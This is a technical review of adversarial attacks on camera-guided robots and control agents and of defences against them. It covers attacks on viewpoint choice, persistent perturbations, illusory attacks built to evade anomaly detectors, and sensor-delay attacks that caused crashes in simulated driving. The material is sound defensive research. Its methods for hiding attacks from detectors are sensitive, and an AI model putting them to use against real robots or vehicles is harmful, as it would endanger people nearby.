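Wu and colleagues tested car detection in CARLA with patches on billboards. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurate its boxes are. MIM lowered it from 46.6% to 30.6%, and EAD raised it back to 39.4%, recovering about half of the loss. Yang, Wu and colleagues put patches on the sides of the cars. Four attacks cut the undefended detector's average precision from 80.97% to between 28% and 39%, but with REIN-EAD it stayed at about 82% under all four. With PatchZero it was about 75% under three of the attacks but only 40.51% under the fourth, a camouflage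 pattern that does not look like noise. The same 41 vehicle models appeared in training and testing, though in different locations, so REIN-EAD may have learned the best angles for those cars.

### What it would cost a navigating robot

EAD and REIN-EAD control only two angles of a camera that circles an object at a fixed distance, and they succeed by naming or locating the object. None of these tasks is goal-directed navigation, because the camera has no destination. It also meets no obstacles, and the papers do not measure path length or collisions.

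These movements would take a navigating robot many actions. The robot has to move to a new position, because turning on the spot does not change where it sees the patch from. To see an object 2 m away from 45 degrees further round, Habitat's robot has to turn away from the object, travel about 1.5 m and turn back to face it, which takes about 18 turns and 6 forward steps. Returning to its route takes another 24 actions, so one extra look uses nearly a tenth of the 500 available. On a route of 8 m, the 3 m detour lowers SPL from 1 to 0.73.

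Small changes of viewpoint take only slightly fewer actions than large ones, because the robot still has to turn away and back. A 10-degree change takes about 19 actions, so the 15 moves between 16 views would take about 285, more than half the episode. A robot with a swivelling camera or wheels that roll sideways would avoid most of the turning. Computation takes little time by comparison. REIN-EAD takes 11.5 milliseconds per input, apparently for a single view, which would be about 0.2 seconds for all 16.

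The robot gets some new views just by following its route. But if it walks straight towards a television, it sees it from the same angle at different distances, so a patch optimised for frontal views may keep working. The robot could reserve deliberate detours for decisions it can't undo, especially "stop".

A detour also increases the risk of collision. The space beside an object may contain furniture, and a robot without a depth sensor would have to avoid it using the same camera images that the attacker is manipulating. A robot that stops to inspect a poster may also block a corridor.

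### Patches that work from every angle

An attacker who knows the robot will look again can optimise the patch for all the viewpoints the robot might choose. The adaptive attack in both papers does this by averaging over random camera movements within the permitted range, and it also targets the recurrent perception network. This attack reached 22.11% against EAD in the dodging test and 28.96% against REIN-EAD on objects.

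The true vulnerability may be higher. Wu and colleagues also computed gradients through EAD's complete four-step sequence, including its actual movements. This attack used more information about the system, so it should have been at least as strong, but it succeeded in only 15.79% of dodging tests. They suspect that the gradients vanished or exploded. Yang, Wu and colleagues could not run it on the 16-step REIN-EAD because it needed too much memory.

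### A pattern that every view carries

Neither paper tests a universal perturbation fixed to the image. That kind of perturbation would probably defeat this defence, because it stays in the image when the robot moves to a new viewpoint. (The "UAP" attack in the car tests is a single patch design placed on all the vehicles.) Ying and colleagues' image-wide patterns misled Habitat agents through entire episodes, from hundreds of different positions. Combining such views is like the example with odds of 729 to 1.

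Movement can still expose the pattern through the motion check, and for that purpose turning on the spot is enough.

### Attacking the choice of viewpoint

The movement policy is also a neural network, and it takes as input a belief that the patch has already influenced. Both papers describe an attack designed to keep the camera still, so that the system gets the same misleading view each time. The attack succeeded in 9.38% of impersonation tests and 16.84% of dodging tests against EAD, and in about 2% of each against REIN-EAD.

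These figures may be unreliable. As printed in both papers, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal L(\hat y,y)+c\,\|a\|^2, \qquad c>0,$$

where $a$ is the camera movement. This rewards large movements, and keeping the camera still would require a minus sign. It may be only a misprint, but if the software uses the same formula, the attack pushed the camera to move and nobody has tested the frozen case.

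An attacker could also steer the camera towards the angles where the patch works best, or keep the system uncertain so that it never stops looking. Neither paper tests these attacks. The second attack would be particularly harmful to a navigating robot because, at 24 actions per look, about 20 looks would use up a Habitat episode, even if the robot never misidentified anything. A fixed limit on extra views would prevent this, but the robot would then have to decide while it was still uncertain.

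## Training and memory: policies that use the past

Even without an added defence, most navigation agents combine observations over time in a recurrent state, a map or a store of recent frames. This memory can reduce the harm from one false frame, because the agent also uses many other observations to estimate where the robot is. It can also preserve the error after the attack has stopped.

### How memory weakens an error and then keeps it

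One image of a white wall could come from either end of a corridor, but the last twenty frames and actions usually settle which end it is. A recurrent policy can learn to work this out by predicting its situation from the past and then correcting the prediction with the new frame. Reduced to a single number, the robot's distance from a wall, the procedure is

$$m_t = \hat m_t + g\,(y_t-\hat m_t), \qquad \hat m_t = m_{t-1}-u_t.$$

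Here $m_t$ is the robot's estimate, $u_t$ is how far it has just moved towards the wall, and $y_t$ is the distance that the current frame suggests. The gain $g$ is the weight of the new frame. With $g=1$ the agent has no memory. If an attacker shifts the reading by $b_t$, the error of the estimate follows

$$e_t=(1-g)\,e_{t-1}+g\,b_t.$$

With $g=0.25$, an attack that makes the wall look 1 m farther away than it is causes an error of 25 cm after one false frame, compared with 1 m for an agent without memory. After ten false frames the error is 94 cm, so most of the protection has gone. When the attack stops, the agent without memory is correct on the next frame, while the agent with memory is still wrong by 71 cm, and by 22 cm after five clean frames. This kind of memory spreads an error over time without changing its sum over all steps, which helps if only a large error causes a wrong action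 and hurts if a small one is enough.

The same memory leaves 38% of the perturbation when the shifts change sign at random from frame to frame, as much as a seven-frame average would leave. Unlike a fixed-window average, the memory corrects for the robot's movement, so it doesn't blur the scene.

A trained network can do better than a constant gain by learning to give less weight to a frame that disagrees with its prediction. But the network computes that weight partly from the frame itself, so a white-box attacker can optimise the frame to receive a high weight.

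Some errors do not fade. An agent that follows the instruction "go past the kitchen, then turn left" must remember whether it has passed the kitchen. If a false frame makes it register the kitchen too early, later clean views don't correct the error, because they could show the corridor before or after the kitchen. The agent then takes the next left turn. The attack by Yang, Shi and colleagues, which altered furniture to redirect HAMT, had to rely partly on this effect.

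### Attacks on agents with a world model

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the timing of an attack matters for four agents from the Dreamer family. Each agent has a world model that predicts its internal state from the previous state and action, then revises the prediction using the camera image. A policy network chooses the action from the revised state. The four agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) differ mainly in how they learned to encode images. The benchmark has twenty simulated control tasks, none of which is a navigation task. Ten have a robot arm do things like press a button or close a window, and the other ten include balancing a pole and making a two-legged body walk.

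The attacker has white-box access and uses FGSM or ten-step PGD to pursue one of five aims:

- change the probabilities of the agent's actions;
- make its choice of action more random;
- lower its estimate of future reward;
- move its internal state away from where the clean frame would put it;
- widen the gap between the predicted and the revised state.

Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the reward estimate did the most harm in 32 and randomising the action in 28. The last two aims, which target memory directly, each did the most harm in only 4. All five attacks reach the policy through the same internal state, so these results do not show that memory is safe. The policy does not use the reward estimate when it acts, but lowering the estimate still does harm, presumably because the change to the shared state also affects the policy's actions.

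Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran the timing tests on four tasks, with budgets from 0 to 0.12. The largest budget is about 31 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The score is the average reward over these budgets, in thousands of points. The table gives the mean score for the five attacks and, for comparison, the score under random noise.

| Frames altered | R2-Dreamer, attacks | R2-Dreamer, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise |
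|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.515 | 0.912 | 0.440 | 0.872 |
| First half | 0.712 | 0.935 | 0.637 | 0.903 |
| Second half | 0.782 | 0.936 | 0.765 | 0.926 |
| Every 2nd | 0.740 | 0.922 | 0.694 | 0.913 |
| Every 4th | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Every 6th | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.928 | 0.954 |

Attacks on the first half of the episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, for both agents and all five attack aims. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the agent's memory after the attack ends. Memory may well contribute, but an agent that falls over during the first half has to get up before it can earn more reward, even if it has no memory. An attack on the second half leaves less time for such after-effects to reduce the score.

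A further experiment, which the benchmark does not include, could separate the two explanations. At the halfway point, the researchers could replace the agent's memory with one computed from clean frames of the same episode, without moving its body. If the agent then recovered much faster, the stored error would be responsible. The distinction matters for a robot because clearing its memory after an attack would help if it had a false belief about which room it was in, but not if it had entered the wrong room. A PointGoal agent with a reliable compass and GPS might lose little when its memory is cleared, but an agent following written directions would lose its place in them.

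The results for periodic attacks look more encouraging. When the attacker altered every fourth frame, scores were within 0.06 of those under random noise, so three clean frames between attacks were mostly enough for the agent to recover. But these attacks followed a fixed schedule and weren't timed to hit the moments that matter. In Atari games, the timed attack of Lin, Hong and colleagues altered only a quarter of the frames and did as much damage as attacking every frame. A score of 0.934 therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do against an attacker who waits for the right moment.

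(The scores for the attack on the reward estimate are identical in the "first half" and "every 2nd" tests, for both agents. One pair may be a copying error.)

### Filters in front of a remembering agent

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also tested whether cleaning each image before it reaches the agent would help. They measured the share of lost reward that a defence restores:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

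If an attack lowers the reward from 900 to 300 and a filter raises it to 600, recovery is 0.5. Recovery is negative if the filter lowers the reward further.

On eight tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most reward against an attacker who did not account for them. Adding Gaussian noise helped less and sometimes lowered the reward further. In the adaptive test, the attacker computed gradients through the filter, or approximated them where the filter has no useful gradient. JPEG compression and median filtering then lost more of their benefit than added noise did, although noise had helped less to begin with. No filter removed the vulnerability. The scores are published in charts, without exact values in the text, but the ordering is clear.

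Recovery also depended on the task. It was highest for sliding a plate, where the plate and the goal stay recognisable in a blurred image, and lowest for balancing a pole, where a filter may erase the thin lines that the agent needs. A navigation agent may face both situations in a room that contains a large sofa and chairs with narrow legs.

None of these filters compares successive frames, so they are not temporal-consistency defences. The agents' memory was the only part of the system that used information from earlier steps, and it was present in every test. The results therefore show that memory alone did not stop the attacks, but they do not show how much worse the agents would have done without it.

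### Fewer patterns, reused over time

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a recurrent state dilutes perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame, so an attacker should keep their direction consistent across frames. Its two-stage attack targets DreamerV3, a later agent of the same family.

In the first stage, the attacker runs the agent without interference for 200 steps, then uses PGD to compute 600 perturbations that lower its estimate of future reward. Each perturbation consists of 12,288 numbers, one for each value in a 64 by 64 colour image. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of data, reduces the collection to 32 patterns. In the second stage, the attacker searches only for the best mixture of these patterns at each step, and smooths the mixture over time:

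$$\alpha_t=0.75\,\alpha_{t-1}+0.25\,\alpha_t^*, \qquad \delta_t=V\alpha_t.$$

The matrix $V$ holds the 32 patterns, $\alpha_t^*$ is the mixture the search finds for the current frame, and $\alpha_t$ is the mixture the attacker uses. If the best weight for a pattern jumps from 0 to 8 and stays there, the weight the attacker uses rises to 2, then 3.5, then about 4.6.

The table compares the attack with others at a budget of 24 brightness levels. "Change per step" is the average change, in brightness levels, in the perturbation at each pixel value from one frame to the next on the walking task.

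| Attack | Change per step | Walking reward | Pong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 952.25 | 21 |
| Frame-wise, largest change in action probabilities | 9.13 | 934.71 | 7 |
| Sun and colleagues' attack | 19.97 | 786.75 | 17 |
| Constant pattern | 0 | 730.86 | 18 |
| CIVA | 0.65 | 703.97 | 3 |

On the walking task, the two attacks that change least over time did the most damage, which fits the argument about memory. In Pong, however, a frame-wise attack came second and the constant pattern was one of the weakest. The Pong results may also be less reliable than they look. They are supposed to be averages over five episodes, but all are whole numbers, which would be unlikely if the scores varied. In a third environment, the survival game Crafter, every average ends in .10. The figures for both games may come from single episodes or from identical episodes.

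On the walking task, removing CIVA's smoothing made the attack slightly stronger, lowering the agent's reward from 703.97 to 696.66. Replacing its 32 patterns with random ones weakened the attack and raised the reward to 886.54, so the choice of patterns was important. A full-pixel PGD attack on each frame was also weaker than CIVA, with a reward of 832.21. The PGD attack could in principle produce any perturbation that CIVA can, so its weaker result reflects a poor search, not a limit on what frame-wise perturbations can do.

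The evidence therefore favours a small set of well-chosen patterns more than it favours smoothness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not attack a version of DreamerV3 without memory, so their explanation that the recurrent state dilutes frame-wise attacks remains untested. One comparison hints that agents like DreamerV3 are harder to attack. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of one brightness level reduced the DQN agent of Zhang, Chen and colleagues to the worst possible Pong score, while DreamerV3 kept a positive score under a budget 24 times as large. But the two agents differ in much more than memory, and the attacks on DreamerV3 began only after 200 steps.

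### Training against perturbations that persist

In adversarial training, an attacker alters the agent's observations while the agent learns a policy that earns reward despite the changes. The learned policy depends on how the perturbations behave over time. If they vary independently from one time step to the next, the agent can earn more reward by averaging them out, but averaging is of little use against a constant offset.

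In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained policies against temporally coupled perturbations, which persist because each can differ from the previous one by at most $\kappa$. They usually set $\kappa$ to a fifth of the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, so an attacker needs ten steps to move a reading from its highest permitted offset to its lowest. A $\kappa$ of $2\epsilon$ or more has no effect, because no two perturbations within the budget differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

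Coupling can only remove options from the attacker, so the best coupled attack can never be stronger than the best independent one. Liang and colleagues nevertheless found that coupled attacks often did more damage. Against one robustly trained agent, the attack was most effective with $\kappa=0.02$ and became weaker as they relaxed the limit. The unrestricted attackers must therefore have missed stronger attacks. The coupling probably helped by narrowing the search to sustained pushes in one direction, which can topple a simulated body more easily than alternating pushes.

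An agent that withstood a trained frame-wise attacker in older robustness tests may therefore still be vulnerable to a slow perturbation within the same budget, because the attacker never found it during training.

### GRAD: training as a game

GRAD, the training method of Liang and colleagues, treats the agent and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game, in which any reward one gains the other loses. A single policy may not be enough in such a game. For example, policy A might earn 10 points if the attacker pushes left and 2 if it pushes right, while policy B earns 4 and 8. An attacker who knows the policy can hold A to 2 points and B to 4. If the agent instead picks a policy at random for each episode, choosing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, it earns 6 points on average whichever way the attacker pushes.

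GRAD builds such mixtures step by step:

1. It starts with a few agent policies and a few attackers, and measures how much reward each agent earns against each attacker.
2. It computes the equilibrium, the pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by switching alone.
3. It trains a new agent policy against the attackers' mixture and adds it to the collection.
4. It trains a new attacker against the agents' mixture and adds that too.
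5. It measures the new pairings and repeats the process until new policies bring almost no improvement.

Liang and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a limited length and the agent has a fixed number of discrete actions. Habitat's four actions would meet the second condition, but the continuous actions of the simulated bodies in their experiments do not.

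The tests used five such bodies, from the one-legged Hopper to Humanoid, and the agents received numerical readings, not images. The researchers trained new attackers from scratch against each trained agent, so the attacks were adaptive. In one test, the coupling limit applied to the mean of the last ten perturbations, so a longer history constrained the attacker. In the table of rewards, the first column is for agents trained in alternation with Sun and colleagues' attacker. The WocaR method estimates the worst possible reward without training an attacker.

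| Body | Alternating training | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD earned between 5% and 36% more reward than the better of the other two methods. Although it was trained against slow perturbations, it also did well when perturbations could change at every step. When the attacker altered actions instead of readings, GRAD's lead on Humanoid was 17% against independent attacks and 40% against coupled ones. When the attacker could alter both readings and actions, GRAD led on all five bodies under either kind of attack.

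Part of the lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the agent's body, while the alternating methods trained for 2 or 10 million. Both sets of policies had recurrent memory, so the comparison tests the training method rather than the benefit of memory. Training took 20 to 40 hours on one graphics card, using small networks that process only numerical readings. Liang and colleagues leave images to future work, and a navigation agent that renders a scene at every step would need much more computation.

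### TCRL: keeping within safety limits

A single reward can hide safety failures, such as a robot hitting two people on the way to its goal. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore measures safety as a separate cost, and trains the agent to maximise reward while keeping that cost below a threshold. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to coupled perturbations. In its simulations, a ball and a car either circle within a safe area or run between two boundaries. The cost rises when they leave the permitted area or, in the running task, exceed a speed limit. These tasks are closer to navigation than balancing a body is, but the agents again receive numerical readings instead of images.

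The method uses a network to estimate the highest future cost an attacker could cause, considering every action that a permitted perturbation might induce at each step. It also adds constraints that limit the correlation between successive rewards and sudden changes in their distribution. Xu, Yao and colleagues intend these constraints to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards. However, their test attacker already has estimates of both reward and cost, so the experiments do not really test whether the constraints work this way.

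In TCRL, the coupling limit also grows during an episode:

$$\kappa_t=\kappa_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|\delta_{t-1}\|, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

With a budget of 1, a starting limit of 0.2 and $\alpha=0.1$, an attacker who uses the full budget raises the limit to 2 after 18 steps. From then on, the perturbation can jump to any value within the budget, so the coupled attack becomes an independent one.

The table gives the average safety cost under an independent attack designed to maximise that cost ("Independent" in the column headings) and under the coupled attack. The middle method was trained against the independent attack.

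| Task | No robust training: independent | No robust training: coupled | Trained on independent attack: independent | Trained on independent attack: coupled | TCRL: independent | TCRL: coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 76.36 | 75.44 | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 10.59 | 241.54 | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 25.58 | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
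| Car, run | 282.00 | 30.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

TCRL had the lowest cost in all four tasks under the coupled attack, the kind it was designed for. The agent trained on the independent attack had the lowest cost under that attack. An attacker would choose whichever attack works better, so the fairest comparison uses each agent's higher cost. By that measure, TCRL is safer than the other agent in both ball tasks (15.56 versus 25.32, and 6.62 versus 29.32) and less safe in both car tasks (7.58 versus 2.80, and 0.72 versus 0.44).

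The published claim that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times comes from comparing it with the weakest of the other methods on the second car task. TCRL's cost there is half that of the best other method, which was already low. In the first car task, TCRL's advantage of 0.34 over the agent with no robust training is well within the variation between runs.

The rewards are another reason to doubt the coupled attack. It was meant to lower the reward and raise the safety cost, but TCRL received more reward under attack than without it in every task. In the second car task, its reward rose from 759.92 to 899.87, higher than any of the four trained agents achieved without an attack. Xu, Yao and colleagues explain that TCRL gives up reward for safety in normal conditions and that this caution helps it under attack. The attack could also have been poorly suited to TCRL, in which case the low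 safety costs may partly reflect a weak test.

The formulas are also inconsistent. The worst-case cost is defined as the maximum over the actions an attacker could induce, but the printed training target takes the minimum, which would estimate the best case. This may be only a misprint. Removing the cost constraint raised the average cost under the coupled attack in all four tasks, from 3.84 to 17.54 in the first and from 0.18 to 20.52 in the last, so the constraint evidently helps, whichever formula the software uses.

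### Corrupted frames without an attacker

GRAD and TCRL show that training on persistent perturbations can work for small control problems, but they do not show that it works for a robot with a camera. *NavTrust*, by Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, tests seven navigation methods by corrupting their colour images, depth images and written instructions. It also compares four remedies, some of them on a real robot. The corruptions imitate ordinary faults, such as poor light and sensor noise, rather than attacks optimised against the agents. An agent that fails under them would probably be easy for an attacker to mislead, and even one that copes may fail against a perturbation of the same size computed from its gradients.

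Researchers who train an agent on such corruptions have to choose between drawing a new one for each frame and keeping the same one for a whole episode, much like the choice between independent and coupled attacks. Suppose the training software dims the image by a random amount. If it draws a new amount for every frame, the chance that ten frames in a row all fall in the darkest quarter of the range is about one in a million. The agent can learn to rely on the brighter frames in its memory, and it will hardly ever practise navigating a room that stays dark. If the software draws the amount once per episode, a quarter of episodes are that dark throughout, and the agent has to learn to navigate from dim images.

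Training only on constant conditions leaves the opposite gap, because the agent gets no practice with conditions that change during an episode. In the lighting attack of Li, Tang and colleagues, switching a lamp on and off during the episode made SPOC fail far more often than constant light did. Mixing both kinds of episode in training would cover the two extremes, but an attacker could still choose something in between, such as a pattern that drifts slowly over twenty frames. Training would therefore need to vary the rate of change as well as the strength of the corruption.

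## Attacks that stay consistent over time, and how defences should be tested

Every temporal check compares the robot's observations with what it would observe if there were no attack. An attacker who knows about the check can design false observations that are consistent with one another. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the robot's observations and actions have the same distribution under attack as in normal operation, a detector that uses only this data can do no better than chance.

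### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Let $\tau=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots)$ be the observations and actions of one episode. Without an attack, these sequences have some probability distribution $\rho$. When an attacker $\nu$ chooses what the robot observes, they have another, $\rho_\nu$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two differ:

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right].$$

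This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. A perfect illusory attack changes the robot's observations but keeps the divergence at zero, which means each sequence is equally likely in attacked and clean episodes. Any detector raises an alarm for some sequences and not for others, so it raises alarms at the same rate in both. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate catches 3% of these attacks.

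Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two starting states, which can be adapted to a robot. Suppose the robot starts at a building's north entrance in a third of episodes and at its south entrance in the rest, and must turn left from one and right from the other. An attacker who always swaps the two views makes the robot fail every time, but the robot then sees the north entrance in two-thirds of episodes. Over 30 episodes, it sees that entrance about 20 times instead of the expected 10, a difference of nearly four standard deviations.

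A more careful attacker always swaps the view at the north entrance but does so only half the time at the south entrance. The robot now sees the north entrance in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, exactly as it should. It turns the right way only when it starts in the south and sees the south, which happens in a third of episodes. Leaving no trace therefore costs the attacker something, because the robot's success rate is 1/3 instead of 0. (The original example has its own reward values, and the victim's expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6.)

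The limit applies only to the data the detector receives. If the robot's owner finds that two-thirds of its deliveries went to the wrong place, the attack is obvious. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim gets no such independent report of its reward while it operates.

### Allowing a small trace

An $\epsilon$-illusory attack lowers the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping $D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon$. (Here $\epsilon$ limits the statistical trace, not the change to each pixel.) A standard result in hypothesis testing turns this into a limit on detection. If a detector has false alarm rate $\alpha$ and catches a share $p$ of attacks, then

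$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}\;\le\;D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu).$$

With 3% false alarms and $\epsilon=0.1$, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the limit is about 6%.

A detector that keeps records across episodes can do better, because the divergences of independent episodes add up. After ten episodes with $\epsilon=0.1$, the total is 1 and the limit rises from 17% to about 69%. Against a perfect attack, the total stays at zero regardless of the number of episodes.

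Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for detectability. The weight of the penalty rises while the attack exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. Estimating the divergence over whole sequences is very hard, so their software penalises a simpler quantity,

$$\big\|\,o'_t-p(o'_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $p$ predicts the next observation from the system's true dynamics. This is the gap between the current false observation and what should have followed from the previous false observation and the victim's action. A defence built on a world model measures almost the same gap, so the attacker is training directly against that kind of defence.

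### Results against a detector and human observers

The tests used four simulated control tasks in which the agent receives numerical readings: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging a pendulum upright, and moving two bodies, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The detector had learned the normal dynamics of each task. It gave every step an anomaly score and raised an alarm when the accumulated scores passed a threshold that produced false alarms in about 3% of clean episodes.

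The table gives the share of attacked episodes that the detector caught and, in brackets, the victim's reward. The unconstrained attack comes from a trained attacker that ignores detection. This attack and the $\epsilon$-illusory attack both had a budget of 0.2 on normalised readings, while the perfect attack could change the readings by any amount.

| Task | Reward without attack | Unconstrained | $\epsilon$-illusory | Perfect |
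|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189.4 | 100% (−1,387.0) | 3.6% (−980.0) | 3.0% (−1,204.8) |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 100% (9.3) | 3.7% (11.0) | 3.1% (30.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 | 100% (−1,643.8) | 0% (−240.6) | 2.9% (5.9) |
| Hopper | 958.1 | 95.6% (−761.5) | 1.56% (−260.9) | 3.1% (679.2) |

The detector caught almost every unconstrained attack and almost no illusory ones. It still had some value, because avoiding it made the attack less damaging in three of the four tasks. In those tasks, the $\epsilon$-illusory attack did only 66% to 71% as much damage as the unconstrained one. In CartPole, the two did almost the same damage.

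On HalfCheetah, the detector raised fewer alarms under the $\epsilon$-illusory attack (0%) than in clean episodes (3.1%). The attacked readings were apparently smoother than real ones, and another detector might detect that difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted $\epsilon$ to this detector's sensitivity in each task. The $\epsilon$-illusory results therefore show only that the attack evades this detector.

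The perfect attack needed no training. In CartPole, the attacker reverses the signs of the first readings, so a pole that leans slightly left appears to lean slightly right. Starting positions are symmetric, so the false start is as likely as the true one. The attacker then simulates a cart from that false start, applies the agent's actions to it and sends the agent its readings. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The same method was weak on Hopper, where the agent still scored 679 points, down from 958, presumably because similar movements work from most starting positions.

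In a small study, graduate students watched short videos of CartPole and the pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as a clean introductory video. They marked 34% of the clean videos as suspicious, compared with 32% of videos under an $\epsilon$-illusory attack and 81% of videos under the unconstrained attack. The paper reports ten participants, but the percentages fit nine, which would give 108 judgements for each of these three kinds of video. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between clean and $\epsilon$-illusory videos. The CartPole videos were also only ten frames long.

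### What the attacker would need on a robot

An illusory attack requires the attacker to see the true state, know the victim's earlier observations and actions, replace the observation at every step, and have a model of how the system responds to each action. These requirements are hard to meet for a robot in a private building, but for a Habitat agent in a published scan, the simulator provides the model. The attacker could pick a second starting position at random, move an imaginary robot from there according to the real agent's actions, and show the agent the views rendered from the imaginary robot's position. The agent would then navigate sensibly through an imaginary episode while its body moved somewhere else. Nobody seems to have tried this on a navigation agent, but it follows from the definition of an illusory attack, provided that the attacker also falsifies the goal coordinates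 and every other reading in the sequence.

If an attacker shows the robot a false view that responds correctly to every movement, moving to look again will not expose the attack. A gyroscope would not expose it either, because a 10-degree turn is the same in the real and false surroundings. A bump sensor outside the attacker's control could expose it, because the robot will eventually hit a real wall while the false view shows it moving freely.

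A small pixel budget rules this attack out, because views from two places in a building differ too much. Replacing a dark doorway of brightness 50 with a white wall of brightness 200 means changing those pixels by 150 levels, and a typical budget allows at most 8. The budget of 0.2 in the control tasks is not comparable, because the agents received at most 17 readings. Under the same $\ell_2$ norm, a budget of 0.2 spread evenly over the 196,608 values of a Habitat frame (on a scale from 0 to 1) would change each value by about a ninth of one brightness level.

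An attacker with a small budget might instead try to hide the perturbation in the camera's noise. If each pixel value has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, adding $\delta$ to a known clean frame produces a divergence of

$$D=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With noise of 2 brightness levels and a perturbation of 0.1 level at every value, this is about 246 for a single frame. A detector that knew the clean frame exactly would almost always catch the attack. Real detectors miss small perturbations because they predict the clean frame with much larger errors. The theoretical limit therefore gives little protection to attackers with small perturbation budgets, who depend on the defender's poor predictions.

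### Genuine readings from the wrong moment

An attacker can also keep each sensor's data realistic without simulating anything, by delivering it late. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, developed this into the Split Temporal Adversary, an attack on simulated self-driving cars. The victim receives a camera image together with a list of numbers that gives its speed and planned route. At each step the attacker decides whether to attack and which of the two inputs to delay. The chosen input $m$ is replaced by its own value from $n$ steps earlier,

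$$o'^{(m)}_t=o^{(m)}_{t-n},$$

with $n=10$ in the experiments, while the other input stays current. Each reading is genuine, so the inconsistency lies between the sensors.

The attack exploits how driving software combines sensor readings. The software pairs readings whose timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, but it does not check whether their contents belong together. If malicious code puts a fresh timestamp on an old camera frame, the software pairs that frame with the current speed reading.

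Xiong and Chang trained the attacker for 800,000 steps, rewarding it only when the car crashed. The attacker receives the true observation, the action the policy would take on it, and the number of attacks remaining. Xiong and Chang call this a black-box attack because it does not need the network's parameters, but it does need control of the data stream between the sensors and the policy.

The tests took place in dense traffic in CARLA. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps, and the attacker could intervene in 30 of them. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are the algorithms used to train the first two policies. DARRL is a method for training driving policies to withstand perturbed observations. The last policy uses a vision-language model. "Pixel attack" is a learned attacker that times PGD perturbations.

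| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays, one input | Random delays, both inputs | Pixel attack | Split Temporal Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

The learned delays caused more than twice as many collisions on PPO as the pixel attack did. They also caused more on SAC, but only by 1.4 percentage points in about 250 episodes, which could easily be chance. DARRL was more vulnerable to the pixel attack. A defence that withstands altered pixels may therefore fail against delayed data, and vice versa.

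The 62% for the vision-language model is harder to trust. Random delays used all 30 permitted interventions and caused no collisions, while the learned attacker used about 27, so the entire effect would have to come from timing. The published variances also look wrong. The random attack averaged exactly 30.00 interventions, the maximum, so its variance should be zero, but it is listed as 0.31, the same as in the PPO test. The result may come from a single set of 50 episodes.

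Xiong and Chang prove that delaying a sensor changes the joint distribution of the readings by at least as much as that sensor's own readings differ between the start and end of the delay. A delay is therefore not a perfect illusory attack, and a check that compares sensors could in principle catch it, though they did not test any detector.

How easily a delayed camera feed can be detected depends on how the robot is moving. Suppose a Habitat robot's camera runs ten steps late while its compass stays current. If the robot has turned 10 degrees at each of those steps, the headings from the image and the compass differ by 100 degrees. If it has been driving down a long straight corridor, the image shows the view from 2.5 m back, which looks almost right. The robot's latest action and its action ten steps earlier were both "forward", so the view changes as expected for the current action. A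 check that uses only the images is most likely to detect the delay when it begins, because the view then jumps backwards.

### Why an unaware attacker is a weak test

Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector had detection rates of 95.6% to 100% against attackers that ignored it, but only 0% to 3.7% against an attacker with the same budget that was trained to avoid detection. An attacker unaware of the detector has no reason to make its observations consistent, so catching it shows only that inconsistency was the easiest option, not how much damage an attacker can do while remaining consistent.

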